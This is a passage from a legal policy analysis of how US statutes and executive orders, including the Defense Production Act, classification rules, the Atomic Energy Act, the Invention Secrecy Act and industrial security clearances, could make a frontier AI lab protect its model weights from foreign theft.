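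Even then, the government might not be able to go ahead, because a separate clause bars it from exceeding $50 million to correct an "industrial resource shortfall" unless Congress passes an Act allowing it. Congress has done so before, for example in 2003, when it allowed $200 million for radiation-hardened electronics. The government could argue that secure capacity isn't an industrial resource and that only the 30-day wait applies, but it would be relying on a fine distinction.

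The president can waive the findings and both limits during a national emergency, or if he determines that action is necessary to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense capability. Trump made that determination on 13 February 2026 for a long list of defense supply chains, including shipbuilding, satellites and microelectronics, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register (2026). The list does not mention AI, so a waiver for lab security would probably need its own memorandum. Even with a waiver, agencies could spend only what Congress has appropriated, because section 303 leaves in force the law that bars them from spending more.

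### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Competing labs could agree on a shared list of technical measures with little antitrust risk, but an agreement to boycott datacentre operators that fall short of it, or to hold back new models until every lab has reached SL4, could look like a conspiracy to restrict competition. Section 708 gives companies a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under similar state laws, when they carry out an agreement that the government has initiated and approved.

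To use the defence, a company must prove that it followed the rules and acted within the scope of the agreement. The government must also have actively supervised the agreement. The company loses the defence if its opponent shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

The most recent use concerns munitions. On 11 June 2026, Trump found that limited production capacity and fragile supply chains might threaten the national defense, and he authorized the defense secretary to arrange voluntary agreements (Federal Register, 2026). This started the formal process but did not create an agreement. *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* (CBS News) reports that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, had been working to launch one since around September. He wanted companies to be able to "communicate and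 work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

A joint security standard for AI labs would need its own version of that process. The statute and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981) would require roughly these steps:

1. The president finds that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense. A new finding about the theft of model weights would be safer than relying on the one about munitions.
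2. A Senate-confirmed official sponsors the agreement, consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission, and gets the Attorney General's approval to approach the labs.
3. The sponsor chairs meetings with the labs. Officials from the Justice Department and the Commission attend, and the sponsor keeps a full transcript. The meetings are public unless the sponsor closes them to protect matters such as classified information or trade secrets.
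4. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency approves the certification.
5. The Attorney General finds that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably do the job.

The participants must be reasonably representative of the industry, so the two biggest labs couldn't write a standard to suit themselves. The agreement lasts five years unless the government renews it. Section 708 is permanent, so the agreement would stay in force if the rest of the Act lapsed.

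The main weakness of a voluntary agreement is that any lab can leave by giving written notice. A lab that found the standard too slow or expensive could leave and lose only its antitrust protection for what it did afterwards. The agreement may still keep labs in if they mostly fear being the only one to slow down, but it won't keep a lab that thinks it can win by moving faster.

### The test order under these powers

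The table shows how far each power could meet the five demands.

| Demand | Section 705 | Title III | Section 708 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the weights against a foreign state | Reports on the measures in place | Equipment, if the facility's owner agrees | A common standard for labs that join |
| Vet the staff | Records of who has access | Little | Common vetting rules |
| Keep weights and methods from foreigners, and publish neither | Records of who has access | Little | A promise to restrict access and publication |
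| Report breaches and admit inspectors | Both, by command | Both, as a condition of funding | Shared reports among members |
| Move training to an approved site | Reports on where training happens | Help with fitting out the site | A promise to use approved sites |

If the lab refuses to cooperate, only section 705 is of much use, and the only demand that section can meet is the one for breach reports and inspections. The government would have a good case for requiring both, as long as it tied them to a defined study of the industry and got a warrant where one was needed. Requiring records of who can access the weights would support the demands about vetting and foreigners, but the government could not use section 705 to make the lab revoke anyone's access.

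A willing lab could go further on those two demands by joining a section 708 agreement. The agreement would give it a defence against antitrust claims and, in an emergency, a narrower defence against some breach of contract claims. It would not give the lab a defence against employment discrimination claims from foreign researchers it shut out of their work.

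## Classifying information that a private company created

Classified information already gets most of the protection that the test order demands. Only people the government has vetted may see it, foreigners generally may not, and whoever holds it must keep it in approved places and report its loss. Classifying a lab's weights would therefore leave the government with little need for the Defense Production Act. But classification applies to information that belongs to the government or comes from its work, and weights that a lab trained with private money do neither. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which Congress made secret no matter who creates it.

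### What officials may classify

Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the rules for classifying information across the government. It appears to still be in force, since its implementing regulations, current to August 2026, cite it section by section. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, Lawrence (2026) describes an October memo in which Pentagon officials blame outdated procedures for "dysfunction" in the system. Their complaint is about how officials handle secrets, not whose information they may classify.

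An official may classify information only if it meets all four of the order's conditions.

| Condition | Would privately trained weights meet it? |
|---|---|
| An official with classification authority makes the decision | Yes. The president has this authority and can delegate it |
| The government owns the information, made it or had it made, or controls it | No |
| The information belongs to one of eight listed categories | Probably, since one category is scientific and technological matters relating to national security |
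| The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage | Yes, for a frontier model that a foreign state wants to steal |

The second condition is the obstacle. The order repeats it in the definition of "information", which covers only material that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. That definition rules out some other routes to classification. For example, a contractor who originates information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to an agency, which has 30 days to decide. The lab in the test order is a federal contractor, but this duty applies to its weights only if they meet the definition.

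The lab owns its model's weights and produced them for its own business, not for the government. An agency that pays to use the model is a customer, just as a bank or hospital would be. The remaining test for classification, and the vaguest of the three, is whether the government controls the weights. In ordinary English, an agency that can forbid the lab to send its weights abroad has some control over them. eCFR's *Subpart I—Reporting and Definitions* defines control more narrowly, as the authority of the agency that originated the information, or of its successor, to regulate access to it. No agency originated these weights, so they don't meet that definition.

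The definition of "control" is easier to change than the rest of the order. A 1995 White House order defined the term in its own text, but the 2009 order leaves the definition to regulations, which the government can amend without a new presidential order. The Attorney General can also interpret the order at an agency head's request. An administration that wanted to classify weights might therefore try to widen the definition to include the power to regulate access. But that power would then be enough to make information classifiable, and export controls alone give the government that power over a great deal of ordinary American technology.

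The order also excludes basic scientific research, but only if it is "not clearly related to the national security". This exclusion would give a lab little protection. Weights are a product rather than research, and an agency could argue that any method for training a better frontier model is clearly related to national security. The exclusion would be more useful to a university mathematician studying why neural networks learn. The lab's methods, like its weights, stay outside the classification system because the government didn't create, commission or control them.

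A president could sign a new order without the second condition. That would change what officials may mark as classified, but it would not by itself oblige an unwilling company to obey the marking. The existing sanctions, which can apply to contractors, include reprimand, suspension, removal and loss of access to classified information. A lab with only unclassified contracts has no such access to lose. Harsher sanctions must rest on "applicable law", so the government would still need a statute to impose them.

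The lab would be unlikely to succeed in a suit under the order, which creates no enforceable rights. The order tells officials not to classify information when they have significant doubt about the need to, but courts cannot review whether they followed even that rule. The lab would do better to carry on as before and make the government show which statute the lab had broken.

### Four cases at the boundary

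When a lab trains its main model privately, nothing about the weights becomes classified, and the order binds nobody at the lab. This remains true if the Pentagon installs the model on a secret network. Seven technology companies agreed to let it do this with their AI, according to the Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026). The military's prompts and the model's replies may be classified, but the lab can keep selling the same model to everyone else.

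For example, the public could buy Anthropic's models throughout the time that the military ran them on classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off the models by September, and that one official she interviewed was paying for Claude at home.

A model that the lab adapts under a government contract is different, because the lab produces it for the government. If the Pentagon pays the lab to tune its model for planning air operations, for example, an official may classify the tuned weights, the tuning examples and the test results if their disclosure would do identifiable damage. The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified examples if it reveals something the separate examples don't. The contract would bind the lab to the classification,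 and nondisclosure agreements would bind the employees who do the work.

Tuning a model for government use does not automatically make it classified. Vincent describes government-tuned versions of frontier models on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for unclassified work. When an official classifies a tuned model, the original stays unclassified, because the lab made it earlier and for other customers. That is a serious gap if the aim is to prevent theft. Tuning mostly adjusts how a model uses abilities it already has, so a spy who stole the original would get nearly everything of value.

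The government has its strongest claim to the weights when the lab trains a model on classified data. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies do this, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. At the time, models could read classified documents but were not being trained on them. Under the plans, each company would put a copy of its model in an accredited datacentre and train it there on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials wanted to start with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

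The resulting weights would probably be classified without a senior official making a new decision. The order's rules on derivative classification require anyone who restates classified information, or generates it "in new form", to carry over the source's markings. Weights that can reproduce a battlefield assessment fit that description reasonably well. The markings would have to include the latest declassification date of any source, so a single document could delay declassification of the whole file, even if thousands of others had earlier dates.

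However, the rules suit documents better than model weights. The order requires an agency to show which portions of a document are classified and which are not. Nobody can do that for weights, which are billions of numbers that each contribute a little to many different answers. It may also be unclear whether the model has retained a particular secret. Testers can show that a model does reveal something but cannot easily prove that it never will, so a cautious official would treat the entire file as classified.

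Here too, the classification would bind the people who work on the copy but would not affect the lab's original model, as long as the lab kept the two apart. If the lab trained its commercial model on answers from the classified copy, secrets could pass into the commercial weights, and the government would have a strong argument that those weights were classified too. A lab could avoid this by moving nothing out of the accredited datacentre.

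The last case is a report that the government writes about a private model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence for new models.

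The government writes this kind of assessment itself, so officials can classify it even though they could not classify the model it describes. The classification binds officials and any lab employees who agree to keep the assessment secret in order to read it, but it does not cover what the lab already knows. An engineer who finds the same weakness independently can write about it, though a colleague who had read the assessment might struggle to prove that he had reached a similar finding on his own. Because the lab in the test order has no facility clearance, officials might decide that they cannot show it the assessment, which could leave the company unaware that its model is dangerous or easy to steal.

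### Secrecy crimes that don't depend on classification

Some criminal laws protect information that no official has classified. The Espionage Act of 1917 punishes people who pass "information relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to receive it, and its main provisions don't mention classification. A prosecutor could argue that such information includes the weights of a model the military relies on.

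Judges have usually asked whether the government itself closely held the information. In 1945 a federal appeals court reversed the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had used public sources to gather facts about the American aircraft industry for Germany. A private lab's model weights fall between those facts and a military secret, because the company guards them but the government may never have guarded them.

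The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 fits better because it makes stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government a crime, and model weights can be a trade secret if their owner has taken reasonable measures to protect them. That condition gives a lab a mild incentive to secure its weights, since careless security could weaken a later prosecution. But both laws punish the person who takes or leaks the information, and neither lets the government tell a lab how to store it.

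### Nuclear information is secret whoever creates it

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, restricts certain nuclear information regardless of who owns it. As the federal judge Robert Warren explained in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the Act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves the category only if the government declassifies or removes it. Lawyers often call such information "born secret".

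Executive Order 13526 leaves Restricted Data entirely to the Atomic Energy Act. On the Act's plain wording, a physicist with no clearance and no government contract who works out a bomb design on her own computer has created Restricted Data. In 2001 the Energy Department applied the Act to commercial work when it classified parts of SILEX, a method an Australian company had developed for enriching uranium with lasers.

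The Act also lets the government enforce secrecy against outsiders. Under section 2274(b), anyone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to ten years in prison. Section 2280 lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction to stop a disclosure before it happens. The government has tested that power against a publisher once.

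### The Progressive case

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He wrote it for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. On 27 February the managing editor sent it to the Energy Department and asked officials to check its technical accuracy.

The officials concluded that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data. They asked the magazine not to publish it, but offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the magazine could publish the rest. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government quickly got a court order. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Warren temporarily blocked publication.

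The magazine argued that the article contained only what a diligent reader could find in public. The government disputed that, and argued more broadly that information from public sources could become secret once somebody had drawn it together. After reading the scientists' affidavits, including one from physicist Hans Bethe, Warren concluded that the article contained concepts that were vital to the bomb and that he could not find in the public literature. He added that even where the facts were public, recognising the relevant ones and putting them together took skill.

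He did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because building one takes a large industrial base and many good scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build one faster.

*The Progressive* relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the Pentagon Papers were about past events, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and, most importantly, no statute had specifically prohibited their publication. He also said that the likely harm would have justified an injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. He seems to have decided the matter by comparing the consequences of the two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe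 the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

Warren was plainly uncomfortable with the result. Before ruling, he offered to send the dispute to five mediators, two of them weapons scientists and two from the media. The parties didn't agree, so on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

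The government's case weakened over the next six months. The defendants discovered that detailed government reports on hydrogen weapons had been on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Warren still refused to lift the injunction in June. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, included much of the same information in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Press Connection*, a small Madison newspaper, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day because an injunction could no longer keep the information secret.

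The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without a ruling (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine published Morland's article in November. In *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, Parker (2009) writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for judges deciding such cases.

It is weak precedent, though. A district judge's opinion does not bind other courts, and a preliminary injunction requires only a reasonable likelihood that the government will win in the end. No appeals court has decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own deductions secret. A lab that wanted to challenge the doctrine would be arguing a question that is still open nearly fifty years later. (The general law on stopping publication in advance is a separate constitutional matter.)

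### Could a model itself be Restricted Data?

A capable model might assemble a weapon design from scattered public facts, as the government accused Morland of doing. If such a model's weights were Restricted Data, uncleared employees could not lawfully work with them, and the government would have powers over a private lab that no other secrecy law provides.

The case for this starts from the phrase "all data", since weights are data and the definition makes no exception for unusual formats. If a model reliably produces a bomb design on request, the design is arguably in the file, just as it would be in an encrypted document that needs a key. Warren's opinion also supports this, because he thought combining public facts could produce something secret. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* applies that reasoning to AI and concludes that instructions for a nuclear bomb in a model's output may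 well communicate Restricted Data, and that a model has a high chance of being held liable even if it has only combined public sources. It adds that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to evaluate what its model produces.

But that argument is mainly about outputs. The Act covers data "concerning" nuclear weapons, and the weights of a general-purpose model don't concern any particular subject, since the model also uses them for unrelated tasks such as translation. A physicist who could design a bomb is not herself Restricted Data, and neither is the software she would use for her calculations. If the ability to produce a secret were enough, the category would include a good deal of ordinary scientific computing. The legal site Just Security also separates outputs from weights in discussing export controls, since a foreign user can get controlled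 information from a public chatbot without access to the weights.

How the model arrives at the answer may matter. If its training data included a leaked weapon design that it can reproduce, the weights store a copy of something that was already Restricted Data, and the government's argument is strong. If the training data instead covered only textbook physics and the model works out the design step by step when asked, the Restricted Data would first exist in the answer, and it would be odd to say that the weights had contained it all along. The better of the two readings of the statute covers outputs but not general-purpose weights, except where the weights store memorised secrets. Warren's concern about the consequences of a mistake suggests that a judge frightened enough by the model might still rule otherwise.

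The question is also hard to settle by experiment, because only somebody who already knows the secret can check whether a design is right. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, had been probing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous nuclear information since April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Claude did not become a government secret as a result, and Anthropic went on selling it. That doesn't prove the weights were legally outside the Act, since officials may have found nothing alarming or preferred to cooperate.

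### A statute making weights secret from birth

Congress could pass an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat that Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research, although they think such classification would be a classic prior restraint on speech. The Act shows that a statute can impose secrecy on private work, but defining what information to classify would be much harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

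Congress would first have to decide which weights are secret. The term "AI weights" is much broader than "atomic weapons" and covers even the file inside a spam filter. Congress could define the secret ones by the computing power used to train them, as President Biden's 2023 reporting requirement did. A lab can calculate that in advance, so it would know when the law applies. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better methods let later models match earlier ones with less of it.

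A definition based on capability would track the danger more closely, but a lab often learns what a model can do only after training it. The weights would have become secret at some unknown point during training, while uncleared engineers were working on them. President Trump's June order avoids this problem by having the National Security Agency test models and designate them. That works for a voluntary programme, but in a criminal statute, a classified threshold would leave a lab unable to tell whether it was breaking the law. The weights would also not be secret from birth if the secrecy began only when an official designated the model.

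Congress would also have to decide which copies and derivatives of a secret model to classify. An exact copy obviously should be classified, and a compressed version probably should be too if it works nearly as well. A small model that a company has trained on a secret model's answers is a harder case, because the two models may have no weights in common. If Congress left such models out, a company could move much of a secret model's ability into an unregulated one, but including them might extend the law to a student who trained a model on a chatbot's answers for a homework project.

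Training methods would be the hardest case. A thief with the methods and enough computing power might not need the weights. But researchers at universities and foreign companies may find the same methods independently, and a law that classified them from the moment of discovery could make it a crime to publish an ordinary conference paper. Exempting methods would protect academic research, but the law would then not cover the lab secrets that are easiest to carry away.

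Finally, the statute would need a way to declassify information. Restricted Data can stay sensitive for decades because building a bomb still takes scarce materials and a large industrial effort. A frontier model may be ordinary within a couple of years, and the government would gain nothing by jailing someone for revealing its weights once anyone could download better ones. An automatic expiry date would solve this problem, but a fixed date might come too early for a model that was dangerous rather than merely valuable.

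In 1946 the government already owned most of the country's nuclear secrets, and most of the people who knew them had worked for it. Frontier weights belong to several private companies, which run them commercially for customers around the world. A statute classifying the weights would therefore have to let companies keep serving the models to the public, or it would shut down the business that paid for them. Labs with private weights already let people use a model while forbidding them to copy its weights, so this arrangement is workable. Congress would have to write the distinction between using a model and copying its weights into the law, because the Atomic Energy Act has no similar provision.

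### The test order under secrecy law

If the lab refuses the test order, Executive Order 13526 gives the government no way to impose any of the five demands on its main model. Officials could classify their own reports on the lab's security, or their intelligence about who was trying to break in, and offer to share these with employees who obtained clearances. The lab might find this material very useful, but it would have to protect only what the government had given it.

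If the lab agreed to train a separate copy on classified data, the ordinary rules for cleared companies would largely impose all five demands on that copy: the lab would have to guard the weights, use vetted staff, keep foreigners out, report breaches and work in an accredited datacentre. But a spy could instead target the original model on the lab's own network, which would have only the protection the lab had chosen.

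The Atomic Energy Act could help with part of the third demand, the ban on publication. If the lab planned to release the weights of a model that had memorised a real weapon design, the government could ask for an injunction. In 1979 it obtained a temporary one the day after it sued. It would have to persuade a judge that the weights disclosed the design and that the lab had reason to believe the release would harm the country. The lab could retrain the model without the nuclear material, and the Act would not then stop it from publishing a model just as useful to a foreign state for nearly everything else.

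## The Invention Secrecy Act

Unlike ordinary classification, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to ideas that private inventors develop with their own money. But the government can use it only after somebody has applied for a patent, and AI labs keep their model weights as trade secrets. At most, the government could use the Act to stop a lab from disclosing an invention it had tried to patent, such as a training method or a chip design.

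### How a secrecy order works

The Act appears in the U.S. Code under *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, as sections 181 to 188 of Title 35. For an invention in which the government has no property interest, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The inventor files an application with the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). Under the rules in USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), a provisional application counts too.
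2. If the Patent Office thinks that publishing the invention might harm national security, it shows the application to the Defense Department and the other designated defense agencies.
3. An agency decides whether disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". If it decides so, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order.
4. The Patent Office goes on examining the application, but neither publishes it nor grants a patent.
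5. The order expires after a year unless the agency determines that the national interest still requires it. The agency can renew it any number of times.

If the government has a property interest in an invention, for example because it paid for the research, the agency with that interest can ask for a secrecy order directly.

An order in force during a war or national emergency can last much longer without renewal. President Truman's emergency proclamation of December 1950 kept secrecy orders in force until March 1979, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

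An inventor can petition the Patent Office to lift or modify an order, but the office sends the petition to a defense agency, which decides it. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the Patent Office estimated that it would receive five petitions a year to lift an order. The inventor can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

Anyone who knows of an order and willfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The Patent Office may also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the inventor loses any claim to compensation.

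Inventors cannot avoid the screening by applying abroad first. If an invention was made in the United States, they need a licence to file abroad until six months after they file their US application. The US application counts as a request for the licence. Anyone who willfully files abroad without the required licence faces the same criminal penalties and can also lose the US patent. While a secrecy order is in force, the Patent Office cannot grant the licence unless the agency that requested the order agrees.

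### How often the government uses it

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Over the preceding 12 months, the office had issued 356 orders, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the new orders.

None of the 356 was a "John Doe" order, the name officials use for an order on a private inventor. There had been 25 in fiscal year 2023 and one in 2022. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) reports 18 John Doe orders for fiscal year 2025 and a total of 6,543 secrecy orders in force. He adds that he has never encountered a secrecy order in more than 25 years of practice.

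The figures don't show whether any of these orders concern AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government had not released its current criteria for choosing inventions, so outsiders could not tell how widely it applied the Act.

### Compensation

Once the Patent Office tells an inventor that only the secrecy order is blocking the patent, the inventor can ask the agency responsible for the order to pay for the damage the order caused and for any government use of the invention. If they cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of the amount it considers just, and the inventor can sue for more under 35 U.S.C. § 183. For example, an agency that valued the loss at $4 million could pay $3 million, and the inventor could seek more in court.

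Few inventors have sought compensation. The House Committee on Government Operations heard in 1980 that inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand secrecy orders that the armed services' patent board had requested. The department had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

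The main difficulty is proving a loss. An inventor who may not show the invention to customers or investors has little evidence of what they would have paid. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the Court of Claims accepted that lost financing, lost licences and blocked demonstrations could justify a claim, but after a trial the inventor recovered nothing because his evidence was speculative (Sierra IP Law, *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*). In *Hornback v. United States* (1994), a federal appeals court held that an inventor's only remedy was under section 183, which ruled out suing for a taking of property under the Fifth Amendment. A frontier lab would have better evidence than most inventors because it has paying customers and detailed revenue figures.

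Courts have said much less about whether the orders themselves are lawful. By 1980, no court had reviewed whether the government was right to impose a particular order or whether the Act violated the First Amendment. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued on constitutional grounds in 2014. The government lifted its orders and paid them $63,000 before trial, leaving the constitutional question undecided.

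### The 1978 cryptography orders

In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device invented by George Davida, who taught electrical engineering and computer science there. Six months later the Patent Office sent Davida a letter warning that he could be fined and imprisoned for disclosing the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents. The letter did not explain why or for how long the invention had to be secret, or whether Davida could appeal, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

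Carl Nicolai and two other engineers in Seattle applied to patent an inexpensive voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Schneier on Security's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal history of how the National Security Agency (NSA) handled their application. Two of the agency's directorates, including the one responsible for protecting US communications, thought the scrambler should not be classified. One official, Howard Rosenblum, argued that it relied on well-known techniques and that too many similar systems were already public. But the director, Admiral Bobby Inman, decided to "err on the side of national security" and requested a secrecy order.

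Both orders lasted only a few months. The government lifted Davida's in June 1978, after protests and wide press coverage. Nicolai and his partners took their story to the journal *Science*, and Senator Warren Magnuson asked the Commerce Department to give them a hearing, but they never got one. Instead, the NSA announced that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived", according to Reason's *Data Privacy*, and the government lifted the order on 11 October, nine days before the inventors' one-year deadline for claiming their original filing date abroad.

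The publicity worked partly because the NSA had a weak case, at least against Nicolai, whose techniques were already known. A lab could campaign far more effectively than three engineers in Seattle, but if its training method were unknown outside the company, officials would have a much better reason to keep the order.

The NSA later turned to persuasion. Under a voluntary scheme, cryptographers could send the agency their papers for review when they submitted them to journals. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it resolved both cases with the authors. But Wallerstein pointed out that cryptography then involved only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, so the scheme might not suit other fields. The NSA also worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

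### Why the Act misses model weights

Section 181 deals with the harm that could follow if the Patent Office published an application or granted a patent. The Act does not require anyone to apply, and without an application the government has nothing to put under a secrecy order.

A lab has little reason to apply for a patent on its weights. Patent law gives inventors a temporary exclusive right in return for explaining their inventions to the public. Publishing the weights would give away the product, and a file of numbers would probably not count as a patentable invention anyway. Trade secret law protects the weights without any filing.

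The Act would be a poor defence against spies even if it did cover weights. It punishes people who "willfully" disclose an invention, and a lab that lost its weights to a foreign state because it kept them on a badly protected server would not have done so willfully. The Act also does not require inventors to match the Patent Office's own precautions for documents under secrecy orders, which USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) describes as including a locked vault, cleared staff and a ban on electronic filing. Applicants must follow the classification rules if their applications contain classified information, but a private lab's invention normally contains none.

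### A lab that applies for a patent

The government would have its best opportunity if the lab invented a method that halved the cost of training and expected its rivals to find it soon. A patent might then be worth more to the lab than trying to keep the method secret. Suppose the lab applies for a patent and the Defense Department obtains a secrecy order.

A secrecy order would cover the method itself, in any form, as well as the patent application, according to BlueIron IP's *Patent Law FAQ*. The standard wording forbids disclosing the invention to anyone who did not know of it before the date of the order, including the applicant's own employees.

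| What might happen | Would the order prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The lab publishes the method in a paper | Yes |
| The lab explains the method to a newly hired engineer | Yes, unless a defense agency permits it |
| Foreign researchers who already know the method keep using it | No |
| The lab trains models with the method and sells access to them | No, as long as customers cannot learn the method from the models |
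| The lab releases the weights of a model it trained this way | Only if the weights reveal the method |
| A rival independently discovers the method and publishes it | No, if the rival doesn't know of the order |
| A spy copies the method from the lab's network | No |

The release of weights is the hardest of these to judge. The House Committee on Government Operations gives a useful comparison from the Second World War, when the Navy developed a paint that kept ships' hulls clean. A Navy lawyer testified in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to work out the recipe within a reasonable time, but that a patent application would be "a book which tells the complete story".

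If nobody can work out from the weights how the lab trained the model, the weights are like the paint, and the lab could release them without disclosing the invention. But some products reveal how they work. The government classified a set of radar-absorbing tiles in the 1960s, apparently because laboratory tests could have shown how they affected radar. Weights may reveal a model's architecture in a similar way, since RAND thought a thief might be able to work it out from them. If the lab had tried to patent the architecture, the government could argue that releasing the weights would disclose "material information" about the invention. This is the closest the Act comes to controlling weights, and it would prevent only a deliberate release.

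A secrecy order on a chip design would disrupt a lab more than one on a training method. The people who already knew the method could go on using it, but most labs would need an outside manufacturer to make a chip. A lab that had not yet shown its design to a manufacturer would need permission to do so, and a defense agency might well refuse if the factory was abroad. The government would then be holding back an American company to protect that company's technology. The lab would also have a stronger claim for compensation, because it could show how much more it was spending on other companies' chips.

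The lab could not end the order by withdrawing its patent application, because the Act has no provision for this. It would have to wait for the agency to lift the order or let it expire. Other labs would probably respond by keeping similar inventions to themselves, so the government would have few chances to use the Act this way again.

### The test order under the Act

A secrecy order would not help with three of the test order's demands: guarding the weights, reporting breaches and admitting inspectors, and moving training to an approved site. Each requires the lab to act, but a secrecy order only forbids disclosure.

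The government could use the permit system for limited vetting. A lab that wanted to tell more people about an invention under a secrecy order would need a permit, and a defense agency would decide whether those people qualified. But the agency would screen only the people the lab wanted to tell about that invention, not everyone with access to the model weights.

The Act is most useful for meeting the demand that methods be kept unpublished and away from foreigners. It could stop the lab from publishing an invention it had tried to patent, or from explaining the invention to foreigners who had not yet learned of it. But many of this lab's researchers are foreign nationals, and some may already know the invention because they helped create it. The Act would not cover the lab's other methods or its weights unless the lab filed a patent application that disclosed them.

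## Facility clearances under the National Industrial Security Program

Unlike a secrecy order, a facility clearance requires a company to vet staff, secure the classified information it holds, report losses and let government inspectors in. But these duties protect only classified information, and the weights on a lab's commercial network are not classified. A company also has to agree to take part, so the government would first have to offer the lab something it wanted.

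### Who runs the programme

President George H. W. Bush created the National Industrial Security Program in January 1993 to replace the separate schemes that agencies ran for their contractors. His *Executive Order 12829* (National Archives, 1993) put the Secretary of Defense in charge of inspecting companies and deciding which may see classified information. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020) contains the detailed rules, which form Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

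The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, administers the program for the department and 35 other agencies. It covers an estimated 90% to 95% of the government's classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities. Some agencies, including the Energy Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, still control access to their own classified information.

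### From sponsor to clearance

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. A lab that simply wanted better security would not qualify. The process then runs roughly like this:

1. The sponsor explains to DCSA why the company needs access. It can do this as early as the bidding stage.
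2. The company supplies documents on its structure and a form listing its foreign ties.
3. It names a senior management official with ultimate authority over the facility, a security officer, and an official responsible for insider threats. Except in unusual cases they must be US citizens, and each needs a personal clearance at the same level as the company's.
4. DCSA decides which other powerful people, such as directors and majority shareholders, also need clearances. The board can instead pass a resolution shutting someone out of all classified information, if DCSA agrees.
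5. DCSA checks that the company is organised and located in the United States, has a record of lawful conduct and is not under unacceptable foreign influence.
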